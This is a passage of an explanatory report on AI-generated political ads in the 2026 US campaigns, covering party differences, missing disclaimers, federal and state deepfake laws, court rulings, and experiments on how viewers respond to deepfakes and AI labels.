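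This fits the consultants' survey in which more Republicans than Democrats considered fully AI-made ads ethical if the public was told. But voters in the two parties were not far apart on related questions. In a Gallup poll that Rogelberg cites, 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans opposed data centers in their area. Greenwood reports that in an October poll by the AAPC Foundation, a nonprofit associated with the American Association of Political Consultants, 95 percent of likely voters called it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said.

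With only 5 percent left over, most Republicans must have objected too, so Republican sponsors were running ads their own voters didn't want. The sponsors may have expected voters to dislike the ads but not blame the candidate, or to object less to a joke than to the practice a pollster described.

Democratic strategists told Shuham that voters' worries about the cost of living, corporate power and authenticity mattered more than any advantage from AI-generated video. Valentina Perez of the ad firm GMMB said it asks clients to consider whether obvious AI would undercut an ad's message. Karthik Ganapathy, who co-founded a Democratic group that wants limits on AI, said many Americans felt they were "on the losing side" of the technology because it might eliminate their jobs or be used to deny their insurance claims.

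The National Democratic Training Committee, which trains candidates, offers a course that advises against making fake videos of opponents because they undermine voters' trust. More than 1,000 people have taken it. Kelly Dietrich, the committee's founder, said Democrats were focused on delivering their message honestly, while "Republicans just want to win." His account flatters his own party. The strategists' reasons are mostly tactical, which suggests that Democrats might change their minds if they came to believe that AI-generated ads won elections.

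Some Democrats campaigned on avoiding AI. In one ad, James Talarico walks through a warehouse full of television sets playing the Republican ads about him and says he does not need AI because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough." Another of his ads, about data centers, carries the label "Made by humans, not AI." A campaign that says this would look hypocritical if it then released a deepfake. Axios reported that Democrats also wanted to make disclosure compulsory if they won back Congress.

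Democrats did use AI for work that voters don't see. Around 200 campaigns used a tool called CampSight to track what chatbots may be telling voters about candidates. The tool comes from the advocacy arm of the progressive group Run for Something. Others used AI to draft fundraising emails as soon as news broke. One Democratic firm tested its appeals on a set of AI-generated donors but stopped because their responses relied on stereotypes about "coastal folks and people of color".

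In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 83 percent of political professionals said they used AI tools at work at least once a week, up from 59 percent a year earlier. More Republicans than Democrats reported using them daily, so the gap between the parties in AI-generated ads may partly reflect Republicans' greater familiarity with the tools.

The Republican share of the ads counted rose from 70 percent to 80 once Wesleyan's staff began looking for AI themselves. It should have fallen if press attention had inflated it, since reporters are more likely to notice a deepfake of a famous Democrat than a Democratic ad with an AI-generated background. The staff could still have missed subtle uses by either party, but Democrats would need well over 100 undetected ads to match the Republican total.

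### Ads without a disclaimer

Most of the ads on Wesleyan's list had no AI disclaimer. In May, 48 percent had one. By September 4, 69 percent of the ads had none, and those ads accounted for 78 percent of the spending. In October, 27 percent of the 220 ads had one.

According to the September figures, sponsors had spent an average of about $550,000 on each ad without a disclaimer and about $345,000 on each ad with one. Ads with disclaimers therefore made up a smaller share of airtime spending than of the total number of ads.

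Wesleyan's early methods favored labeled ads, because a search for disclaimers finds only those, and the staff added many unlabeled ones later. The fall from 48 to 27 percent therefore does not prove that sponsors became less honest. The decline after September is harder to explain by a change in method, because the staff were already checking ads by then. Only about 8 of the 56 ads added between September 4 and October 11 had a disclaimer.

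Labeled ads are much easier to find than unlabeled ones, so the true share without a disclaimer was probably higher than 73 percent. The figure also covers harmless uses. Viewers lose little if they don't know that AI made a shot of two people shaking hands, but the unlabeled pictures of Jon Ossoff in a salon could badly mislead them.

The percentage of ads with a disclaimer doesn't measure how noticeable or clear the disclaimers were, and some in Texas and Michigan were faint or vague.

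## What the law required of AI-generated political ads

Many ads on Wesleyan's list without an AI disclaimer broke no law. Congress has never passed a law on AI in political ads. By October 2026, 31 states had, but many of these laws apply only in the last weeks before an election, and most exempt satire. Judges had also ruled against the laws in California and Hawaii.

### Congress and the federal agencies

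Federal law requires sponsors to identify themselves in their campaign ads. That requirement appears to cover ads made with AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024), but sponsors do not have to disclose that they used AI.

Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, introduced the REAL Political Advertisements Act in May 2023. The bill would have required political ads with AI-generated content to carry a disclosure at the beginning or end, according to a 2023 Verge article. Neither chamber passed it, and it expired with that Congress in January 2025. A Senate committee approved another disclaimer bill in May 2024, but it did not become law either.

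The advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, for a rule saying that the existing federal ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deliberately deceptive AI content. The FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that the ban has two parts. A candidate or a candidate's agent may not pretend to speak for another candidate or party in a way that damages them, and nobody may pretend to represent a candidate or party in order to raise money.

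The commissioners deadlocked on the group's first petition in June 2023. They opened a second petition for public comment that August and received more than 2,000 responses. On September 19, 2024, they decided not to write a new rule and instead adopted an interpretation of the existing one. The consultants' association, AAPC, gives the vote as 5 to 1 in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. Under this interpretation, the ban is "technology neutral", so it covers fraud committed with AI just as it covers a forged signature. Most commissioners seemed to think they lacked the authority to go further.

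In *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, had accused the agency of preparing to "punt" on a simple request. The interpretation was of little use to the targets of the 2026 ads. The ban's provision on damaging an opponent applies only to candidates and their agents, so it does not seem to cover a super PAC such as Senate Leadership Fund. Candidates who put their own names on an ad also have a defense. Ken Paxton appears at the end of "King James" to approve the message, so it would be hard to argue that he was pretending to speak for James Talarico's campaign.

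In July 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed requiring radio and television stations to ask political advertisers whether an ad contained AI-generated content, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If it did, the station would have had to tell its audience just before or during the ad and record the answer in its public file of political ad sales. Ads shown only online would have needed no notice.

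The FCC's commissioners voted 3 to 2 along party lines to seek comment on the plan. The FEC's Republican chairman, Sean Cooksey, had already warned that it would intrude on his agency's authority and "sow chaos among political campaigns", according to ABC News' *FCC pursues new rules for AI in political ads*. The FEC's Democratic vice chair, Ellen Weintraub, thought the FCC's expertise could help. Brendan Carr, one of the two Republicans who voted no, called the effort "as misguided as it is unlawful", according to TV Technology's *FCC's Carr Opposes Effort to Require Disclosure of AI-Content in Political Ads*.

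Carr became the FCC's chairman in January 2025, and the proposal never became a rule. In June 2026, the law firm Wiley Rein told clients in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) that federal law still did not regulate such ads.

### Which ads a station can refuse

An older broadcasting rule affected the 2026 ads more than any of these proposals. Under the Communications Act of 1934, a station that sells airtime to a candidate may not censor the candidate's ad if the candidate's own voice or picture appears in it. Stations must also sell a reasonable amount of time to candidates for federal office. The Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that nobody can sue stations for defamation over these ads, because stations have no choice about the content.

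A station can refuse an ad from an outside group, such as a super PAC, a party committee or a nonprofit, or stop airing it after a complaint. If the station keeps running a defamatory ad from one of these groups, the person attacked can sue both the station and the sponsor.

Whether a demand to take down a deepfake is likely to succeed therefore depends heavily on who paid for the ad. Stations were free to remove the salon ad when Jon Ossoff demanded it, because its sponsor, Senate Leadership Fund, was an outside group. A warning letter from his lawyers would have given them a reason to review the ad closely, since a station that ignores such a letter has a weaker defense if it is later sued. But a station that removed the ad would have lost the group's money, and outside groups usually pay more than candidates do for the same airtime.

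Talarico could not have expected the same help with "King James" on television. It was Paxton's own ad and he appeared in it, so a station could not have rejected it for showing a fake Talarico or misquoting him.

The rule also complicates any plan to make stations responsible for AI labels. FIRE (2024), a free-speech group that opposed the FCC's proposal, argued that the proposal would put broadcasters in a dilemma because they have to run political ads unaltered. Stations would also have had to rely on what sponsors told them about the use of AI in the ads.

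### The platforms' own rules

Websites and streaming services do not have to carry anyone's ads, and they can set almost any rule they like for political ads. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

Since November 2023, Google has required election advertisers to disclose synthetic content that realistically depicts people or events, except for minor edits such as color correction. Meta adopted a similar rule in January 2024 for political ads on Facebook and Instagram. Advertisers must disclose when they have used AI or other digital tools to show a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do, to create a realistic person who does not exist, or to fake an event. Meta then adds a notice to the ad, and can reject ads whose sponsors fail to disclose.

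Both companies rely largely on advertisers to tell the truth about how they made an ad. Their advertising rules do not cover videos that campaigns post for free. YouTube, however, has a separate labeling rule for ordinary uploads, which is why the fake Chuck Schumer video had two labels.

X has a general policy against misleading synthetic media but gives itself broad discretion to decide what is harmful. Most of the AI-generated ads that Citizens for Sanity made about Talarico were still on the group's X profile on June 22, according to Tuquero. Meta and X replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users, The Express Tribune reported, so a false claim in a properly labeled ad may go unchallenged.

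### How the state laws work

Solender counted four states that prohibit certain deepfakes in political ads and 27 more that require some form of disclosure. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* gave the same total in July and named Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas as the states with bans. MultiState's total includes the laws that courts blocked in California and Hawaii. It can also be hard to tell a ban from a disclosure rule. In 2024, staff of the Montana Legislature listed Oregon as a state that only requires a disclaimer.

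The number of states with laws on AI-generated political ads has grown quickly. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, counted 20 shortly after a judge first blocked California's law in October 2024. According to Public Citizen's *Tracker*, Maine, Vermont, Tennessee, Maryland and Louisiana enacted laws between March and June 2026.

Most of the laws cover only fakes that a reasonable person would mistake for real, which leaves out obvious satire. Many also explicitly exempt satire, news organizations and platforms. Some require proof that the sponsor meant to deceive voters, while others punish anyone who should have known that the material was fake.

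Laws that apply only for a set period before an election usually cover the last 90 days. Texas's law covers the last 30 days, and Colorado's covers the last 60 days before a primary and the last 90 before a general election. Colorado also requires a video's metadata, the hidden information stored with the file, to identify the AI tool and the date of creation.

Penalties range from small fines to felony charges. In most states, the candidate shown in a deepfake can sue the sponsor to get it taken down, according to Wiley Rein. In Maryland, only the state can act. Montana and Virginia let candidates sue over the use of their faces and voices, much as a company would sue over its trademark.

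Federal campaign finance law overrides some state rules in federal elections, so a state's AI law may not protect candidates for Congress, even from ads that run in that state.

| State | Main law or bill | Position during the 2026 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | SB 751, 2019 | Ban on deceptive deepfake videos in the last 30 days |
| Minnesota | HF 1370, 2023, expanded in 2024 | Ban on realistic deepfakes made without the person's consent |
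| Michigan | HB 5144 and related laws, 2023 | Disclaimer required |
| New York | Part of the 2024 state budget | Disclosure required, except for satire and parody |
| Kentucky | SB 4, 2025 | Candidates can sue over undisclosed synthetic media |
| Georgia | SB 9, failed in January 2026 | No rule |
| Pennsylvania | HB 811, passed only by the House | No rule for AI-generated candidates |

Minnesota's ban is among the toughest. It applies to anyone who spreads a deepfake to hurt a candidate or influence an election and who knows, or should know, that it is a deepfake. It covers the 90 days before an election, the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the time after absentee voting starts. A first offense can bring 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, and a second within five years can bring five years and $10,000, according to the Montana Legislature's *Statutes Governing the Use of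 AI in Elections and Campaigns* (2024). State and local candidates who break the law also lose their nomination or office. WashU Law's *Political Media* notes that a disclaimer does not make a deepfake legal in Minnesota.

New York requires AI-generated political ads to carry a notice that the image, video or audio has been manipulated. Bruce Blakeman's campaign relied on the law's satire exemption for its *South Park* video, so the dispute was over what counts as satire. In Kentucky, a sponsor can defend itself in court by showing that it disclosed the synthetic media, which is why the "satirical" label on the ad about Thomas Massie mattered.

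A week before the election, Pennsylvania law still did not regulate AI-generated candidates in political ads (Roach, 2026, *Pa. law doesn't regulate AI-generated candidates in election ads*). The state House had passed a bill on the subject in June 2025, but it did not become law. In October 2026, just as Stacy Garrity's fake Josh Shapiro appeared, the state adopted a labeling law with fines of up to $3,000 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pennsylvania AI ads law*). That law applies to commerce and covers AI content that misleads consumers about the "goods or services being advertised" (MediaPost, 2026, *Pennsylvania Passes Bill Requiring Disclosure Of Misleading AI In Ads*).

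### One ad each from Texas, Michigan and Georgia

The Texas law on deepfake videos is narrow. It prohibits creating a deepfake video and distributing it within 30 days of an election with the intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. A violation is a Class A misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail. Paxton's campaign released its "King James" ad in September, before the 30-day period for the November 3 election began on October 4.

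The ad was still on X on October 19, when Solender linked to it, and a prosecutor might argue that leaving a post up counts as distribution. The prosecutor would also have to prove that Paxton's campaign meant to deceive people with the ad, which shows a candidate scribbling on a Bible in crayon. If the law applies only to state races, as FOX 26 Houston reported, it would not cover the Senate campaign's ad at all. Dan Patrick's football ad was about a state race, but he released it about four weeks before the period covered by the law began.

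In Michigan, Front Line Action published its ad about Abdul El-Sayed in September, well within 90 days of the election. The ad's written and spoken AI disclaimers look like compliance, but another Michigan ad went further. In June, Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor, used an AI-generated version of the state's attorney general to read out the disclaimer. She said the video was entirely AI-generated and "depicts speech and conduct that did not occur", according to Hermani (2026), in *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?*

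Michigan has one requirement for ads made largely with AI and a stricter one for deceptive media about a candidate. The second half of Nesbitt's disclaimer is meant to satisfy the stricter requirement. The notice Solender quotes from the El-Sayed ad has no equivalent statement. If the family photograph counts as deceptive media, the notice may have fallen short of the stricter requirement, unless federal law prevents the state from applying it to Senate races.

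Georgia had no AI rule that Senate Leadership Fund's unlabeled salon ad could break. SB 9 passed both chambers in March 2025, but lawmakers never completed it. In Michigan, the same ad would probably have needed a disclaimer, because the scenes look real and Ossoff did not take part in them. In Texas, it would have been legal when the group released it on September 4, because the election was still 60 days away.

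### California and Hawaii lose in court

The First Amendment gives political speech its strongest protection, even when the speech is false. That has made the broader state laws hard to defend.

The most detailed ruling came in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a challenge to two California laws. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a parody ad in which an AI-generated Kamala Harris calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom condemned the video and that September signed AB 2839, which allowed lawsuits over "materially deceptive" election content, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such content. Kohls sued within minutes of the signing, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page from his lawyers. X, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and others later filed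 their own suits.

Judge John Mendez struck down the platform law on August 5, 2025, as reported in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). He held that Section 230 overrode it. On August 29 he also ruled against AB 2839, in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025).

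Mendez first noted that AB 2839 covered deepfakes likely to harm a candidate but not ones likely to help. The law also let broadcasters, and candidates who made deepfakes of themselves, avoid liability with a disclaimer, while other speakers faced stricter rules. A law that treats speech differently according to its viewpoint or its speaker has to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that it has a compelling goal and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it.

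California met the first half of the test because Mendez accepted that deepfakes can mislead voters and threaten elections. But he found that the state had not tried milder measures. It could have limited the law to lies about when and where to vote, or let only the injured candidate sue. It could also have paid for public education or relied on fact-checking and replies from opponents. Defamation and privacy law already gave politicians some protection, and AB 2839 went much further by letting anyone who received a deepfake sue, even over a repost.

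California argued that the law allowed parody as long as it was labeled. Mendez replied that the required text would fill the screen in many videos, and that a compulsory label would "kill the joke". He also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might hurt the candidate with some voters and help with others, so its maker could not know in advance whether it was legal. The state's lawyer would not say in court whether the law covered the Harris video.

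The law firm Wiley Rein attributes the California and Hawaii rulings to the lack of an exemption for satire. But Mendez's objections were much broader, and adding an exemption would not by itself have resolved them.

His order protects only the plaintiffs from California's enforcement of AB 2839. The state appealed to the Ninth Circuit that September, and the two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026. The plaintiffs' lawyers' case page lists no later ruling. A separate California law still requires political committees to label ads generated or substantially altered by AI, and the legislature's latest bill on deceptive election media, AB 502, became law in September 2026.

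In Hawaii, Judge Shanlyn Park struck down a similar law on January 30, 2026, in another case brought by The Babylon Bee. That law barred people from recklessly distributing deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's reputation or changing how people voted, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that Park found the law discriminated by content and speaker.

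### Minnesota's ban survives for now

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's law, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had reposted the Harris video. They asked for an order suspending the ban while the case continued. On February 9, 2026, the Eighth Circuit refused, without deciding whether the ban is constitutional.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) gives the court's reasons. Kohls had labeled his video a parody, and a reasonable person would not mistake a labeled parody for a real recording. The judges therefore concluded that his videos were not deepfakes under the law and that he was not at risk under it. Franson was at risk because she had shared an unlabeled copy posted by Elon Musk. But she had waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for, so the court would not treat her request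 as urgent.

The same video can therefore be legal when its maker posts it and arguably criminal when someone else shares it. In Minnesota, this would have applied to Brian Shortsleeve's fake video of Maura Healey, which was explained only in a caption.

Kohls's lawyers asked the full court to reconsider in March. They argued that the law depends on how realistic a video is and has no exception for a label outside the video, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026). If they are right, Kohls can sue only because his parody might be a crime under the law.

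X separately challenged the Minnesota law in 2025. The trial judge paused its constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal was over but let its Section 230 argument proceed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino ruled that X could not press that argument. The law punishes people who spread deepfakes to influence an election, and X had described itself as "agnostic" about why its users post things, MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported. A Fourteenth Amendment claim also failed, according to FindLaw. X's free-speech claim remained, and Minnesota could still enforce the ban during the 2026 campaign.

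### Why defamation suits are hard to win

Judge Mendez suggested defamation law as an alternative to AB 2839. Under the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a politician who sues must prove that the sponsor made a false and damaging statement of fact with "actual malice", which means knowing that it was false or recklessly ignoring the possibility. Ill will is not enough, and the evidence must be clear and convincing.

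Deepfakes make it easier to prove that a sponsor knew its ad was false. In an ordinary case, the sponsor can say it honestly believed a mistaken news report, but a sponsor that used AI to show Ossoff getting a manicure knew that it had no footage of one.

The politician still has to show that viewers would reasonably take the scene as fact. Courts protect parody that no reasonable person would believe, which would cover John Cornyn's waltz and probably Massie's hotel trip. The scene must also damage the politician's reputation. A manicure would hardly do that, so Ossoff would have to argue that the ads accused him of spending campaign money on himself. El-Sayed would have a better argument about the "Celebrate 9/11" card, but Front Line Action could reply that the board game symbolized its opinion of him. The National Republican Senatorial Committee could point out that Schumer and Talarico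 really wrote or said most of the words in its ads.

The other obstacle is that a defamation case can take years, so a candidate might win damages long after losing the election. Judges very rarely order anyone to stop publishing political speech before a trial.

### Enforcement in 2026

Public disputes over the 2026 ads led to complaints and threats of lawsuits more often than to penalties. Hermani found that by mid-July, AI-generated ads had prompted only one campaign finance complaint in Michigan, although the Republican primary for governor had been full of such ads. One showed the candidate Perry Johnson dodging punches from a rival, and Nesbitt appeared in his own ad driving a tractor toward Governor Gretchen Whitmer as she lay on the ground. Penelope Tsernoglou, the Democratic lawmaker who sponsored Michigan's rules, thought voters needed more protection from "bad actors" because the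 technology was moving so fast.

Neither the Democrats' complaint about Blakeman's ads in New York nor the legal threat against Representative Derrick Van Orden in Wisconsin is known to have led to a ruling before the election.

In the one major prosecution from the previous cycle, New Hampshire originally brought 26 charges against Steve Kramer over the fake Joe Biden phone call but did not win a conviction, even though he admitted organizing it, according to *Regulating Election Deepfakes* (Larkin, 2025). An attack ad that does not discourage anyone from voting would be even harder to prosecute.

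### Bans, disclosure or neither

People who favor bans worry most about a fake released in the last days of a campaign, too late to expose it. Public Citizen warns that such a video could change an election's result. Schumer told a Senate committee in 2024, before he became a target himself, that democracy "may never recover" if people cannot tell truth from falsehood, according to Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections*. A ban also avoids the problem of faint or vague labels, because the sponsor cannot run the fake.

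Last-minute fakes are a good reason for a short ban before an election, but most of the best-known 2026 ads came out weeks or months before the vote, so their targets had time to answer. A ban long enough to cover those ads would restrict much more speech, including jokes, and would be harder to defend in court.

Supporters of disclosure say it leaves sponsors free to speak while informing viewers that the pictures are not real. The R Street Institute compares AI disclaimers to the existing notices of who paid for an ad. The institute thought the bans in Texas and Minnesota stood on "shaky legal ground" after the first California ruling.

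Mendez held that disclosure rules also call for strict scrutiny, because they force people to add a statement to political speech. But he objected partly because California had singled out satire for labels instead of requiring them on deceptive content in general. A rule requiring a short notice from every sponsor of a realistic fake would be more likely to survive in court than California's full-screen warning, though a judge could still strike it down.

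A broad rule can also make labels less useful. FIRE argued that the FCC's proposed notices would probably mislead viewers and that campaigns would file complaints just to harass their opponents. If the same warning appeared on an AI-generated handshake and on the photograph of El-Sayed, viewers couldn't use it to tell which one to distrust.

Opponents of any new rule say that politicians should not decide which political speech is deceptive. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026), First Amendment scholar Clay Calvert welcomed the Hawaii decision as a defeat for an overly broad law and a victory for satire. Senator Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, called two of the 2024 Senate bills "over-inclusive" because they covered more than deepfakes, according to The Verge's report on the committee vote. She also thought the states should handle the matter. The WSJ Free Expression opinion article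 *Democrats vs. the AI Ad Machine* noted that AI-made videos had helped two long-shot Republican candidates in California, the home state of two Democrats who want to restrict such videos.

Cheap video helps candidates who cannot afford a film crew, and a vague law could scare them more than it would scare a super PAC with its own lawyers. These are mainly arguments against bans and heavy penalties, because adding a clear sentence saying that a scene did not happen costs a campaign almost nothing. Replies and fact-checks, which Mendez preferred, worked fairly well for a famous candidate such as Talarico but were less available to Zach Dembo, whose race got much less attention.

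### What Democrats planned for 2027

Well before the election, House Democrats planned to make a bill on AI in political ads a priority in 2027 if they won the chamber, according to Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026). Representative Joe Morelle of New York, the senior Democrat on the committee that handles election law, led the effort.

Morelle's *AI Transparency in Elections Act* would require any political ad that used generative AI for its images, audio or video to include a statement disclosing this, according to the bill's official congressional summary. It would have applied to Senate Leadership Fund's salon ads. The bill takes the same approach as Clarke's 2023 bill, and would not address an ad that includes the required statement but misquotes an opponent.

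A different bill, the AI Ads Act from Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, would ban the use of AI to fraudulently misrepresent candidates, according to Schiff's office's *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026). The summary of the U.S. Congress' *AI Ads Act* (2026) describes this as a clarification of the existing ban. The FEC already reads that ban as covering AI, so the clarification would change little unless Congress also extended the ban to outside groups.

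A third bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, would let federal candidates ask a judge to stop a deceptive AI-generated ad. Three Republicans and one Democrat had cosponsored the House version, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 5272*, but that version had not advanced since its introduction in September 2025. Of the three bills, this one would give the targets of such ads the most help and would probably face the most serious First Amendment challenge.

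All three bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. A new version would normally need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and then the signature of Donald Trump, who has posted AI videos mocking his opponents. Even if one became law, it would cover only federal elections, so Pennsylvania would still have to decide what to do about an ad like Garrity's.

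## What is known about the effect on voters

Experiments only partly support the premise behind AI disclaimer laws, which is that voters will discount an attack once they know the footage is synthetic. A viewer can recognize a deepfake and still think less of the person in it, or dislike the sponsor's methods and still vote for the sponsor. Evidence on recognition of the ads, opinions of the target, opinions of the sponsor and trust in real footage therefore has to be considered separately. The experiments used invented politicians, plain test clips or written descriptions rather than the ads that ran in 2026, so they can only suggest how those ads affected voters.

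### Do viewers recognize the ads as synthetic?

Viewers miss many of the newest fake videos. In *DF26* (2026), an estimated 118 anonymous volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, labeled 30 videos per session as real or fake. Half the videos were fake, and the volunteers could replay each one up to ten times. They caught 52.6 percent of the fakes in a new collection, compared with 74.5 and 69.8 percent in two existing ones.

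The volunteers did better than chance at telling fake videos from real ones. They correctly identified 52.6 percent of the fakes and wrongly called about a quarter of the real videos fake. If they had been unable to tell the difference, those two rates would have been about the same. Their main weakness was a tendency to accept videos as real.

People did better in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), in which 195 participants each judged four videos. They correctly identified 72 percent of the deepfakes and 79 percent of the real videos. They were equally confident about both, so their confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy.

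Participants in both studies knew they were looking for fakes, while people who see an ad during a football game usually aren't looking for them. But some political ads contain clues that a test clip lacks, such as a sponsor's name or an absurd scene. Some campaign operatives told Axios in April 2026 that most voters could now tell what was real. That is believable for an ad that shows John Cornyn waltzing outside the Capitol, but much less so for one that shows James Talarico talking to a camera, which is close to what the test clips show.

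*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people are less likely to spot a deepfake when they agree with its content. The response to a deepfake from Sudan's civil war fits this finding. In March 2024, an Israeli news presenter shared an AI-generated recording in which General al-Burhan, the army's leader, appeared to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Only 10.3 percent of the comments analyzed in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) mentioned AI. Most people who distrusted the post did so because it clashed with their political views.

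People who comment on a post are not typical of everyone who sees it. Still, the case suggests that some of Talarico's supporters may have rejected the Republican ads because they liked him, without noticing anything wrong with the picture. Voters who already disliked him had less reason to look closely.

### Do the ads change views of the target?

Many deepfakes reach few people, which limits their effect on voters. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) examined 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Its detector flagged 5.9 percent of the election-related images as deepfakes, but most were harmless or unrelated to politics, and the harmful ones drew only 0.1 percent of all views on X. American sponsors could pay to reach more people, so the Canadian result is a better guide to free posts than to television ads.

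The most detailed evidence on how watching a deepfake affects people comes from Clark and Lewandowsky, who ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute video of a fictional local official, John Carter, apparently filmed in secret as he admitted to a bribe. The researchers made a deepfake version by putting one actor's face on another. They also used a real version with the same script and a control version in which slot machine noise covered the confession.

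Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". Others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or nothing. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The second experiment produced these averages:

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
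| Real confession | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Confession drowned out | −0.29 | – | – |

Without a warning, the deepfake was as convincing as the real video. It had much less influence on viewers who received the specific warning, but they still thought Carter more likely to be guilty than people who had not heard the confession. The difference was 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a medium effect.

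In the first experiment, the gap between warned viewers and the control group was larger, at 0.96 standard deviations. The warned viewers also rated Carter less suitable for public office. Of the 52 who believed the warning and said the video was a deepfake, 28 still judged Carter guilty because of what he appeared to say in it.

The third experiment used generative AI and a nonpolitical subject, a vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat. British participants who knew the video was flagged as fake gave an average rating of 1.04, compared with 2.00 for those who saw the real version without a warning.

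The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that negative feelings can persist after a viewer recognizes an ad as synthetic. Clark and Lewandowsky did not test this directly, because they mostly measured belief in a factual claim rather than feelings. The ratings of Carter's fitness for office come closest to a test, and they support her argument.

The effects would probably be weaker in a real campaign. Carter was fictional, and participants knew almost nothing else about him. The researchers acknowledge that some may have treated the confession as part of the story they had to judge, even if the video was fake. Voters who saw the fake Talarico knew his party, and many had heard him speak or seen his replies. Carter is more comparable to a little-known candidate such as Zach Dembo.

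*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports a similar result from an experiment with nearly 1,000 participants. A warning strongly increased viewers' belief that a video was fake but had a smaller effect on how reliable they thought its information was. The study estimated that the warning explained about 18 percent of the variation in ratings of whether the video was fake and 6 percent in ratings of its information's reliability, after allowing for the experiment's other factors.

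Studies of written messages have had similar results, though they are less relevant to deepfakes. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that nearly 95 percent of people told that AI had written a policy message believed the label. The message was still about as persuasive as an unlabeled one, with an estimated difference of 0.11 points (confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), a nationally representative survey of 3,861 people, found that a label made a news article seem less accurate but had few wider effects.

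People can reasonably still agree with a good argument after learning that an AI wrote it. But a fake confession has no value as evidence once viewers know that nobody confessed, so those who go on believing in Carter's guilt are making a mistake.

None of these experiments compared a deepfake with an ordinary attack ad making the same accusation, so they can't show whether the National Republican Senatorial Committee gained anything by animating Talarico instead of printing his posts beside a photograph. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) interprets earlier research as showing that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change opinions of a single candidate. It also mentions a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who partly blamed a deepfake ad for his defeat. Thomas Massie later did the same in Kentucky,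 but neither man's account measures how the ads affected voters.

### Do the ads hurt the sponsor?

The experiment most often cited as evidence of a backlash predates the 2026 ads. Scott Babwah Brennen's team at New York University showed people online ads for fictional county commission candidates. Some ads carried the AI label required by Michigan, some carried Florida's, and some had none, Brennen explained in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024).

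Viewers of an unlabeled attack ad rated the attacker and the target about equally. A label lowered viewers' opinion of the attacker but did not change their opinion of the target, a result Brennen's team had not predicted. The labels had small effects, partly because many participants did not notice them.

The penalty appeared when people judged candidates of their own party or of no stated party. Their opinion of candidates from the other party was already low, so it could not fall much further. This could matter because, as Brennen pointed out, ads do more to mobilize supporters and raise money than to win over opponents.

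The researchers varied the label, so they measured how much disclosing the use of AI hurts a sponsor, not how much using it does. A sponsor could avoid that harm by leaving the label off, as most sponsors on the Wesleyan list did, as long as voters didn't learn about the AI from reporters or the ad's target. Sponsors therefore have a reason to hide their use of AI.

The label's wording also affected how viewers thought the video was made. Florida's label says the sponsor used generative AI to make all or part of the video. Michigan's says the video was "manipulated by technical means and depicts speech or conduct that did not occur". Viewers of the Michigan label tended to suspect ordinary video editing instead of AI, although it states more plainly that the scene did not happen. Front Line Action's notice on its ad about Abdul El-Sayed resembled Florida's label.

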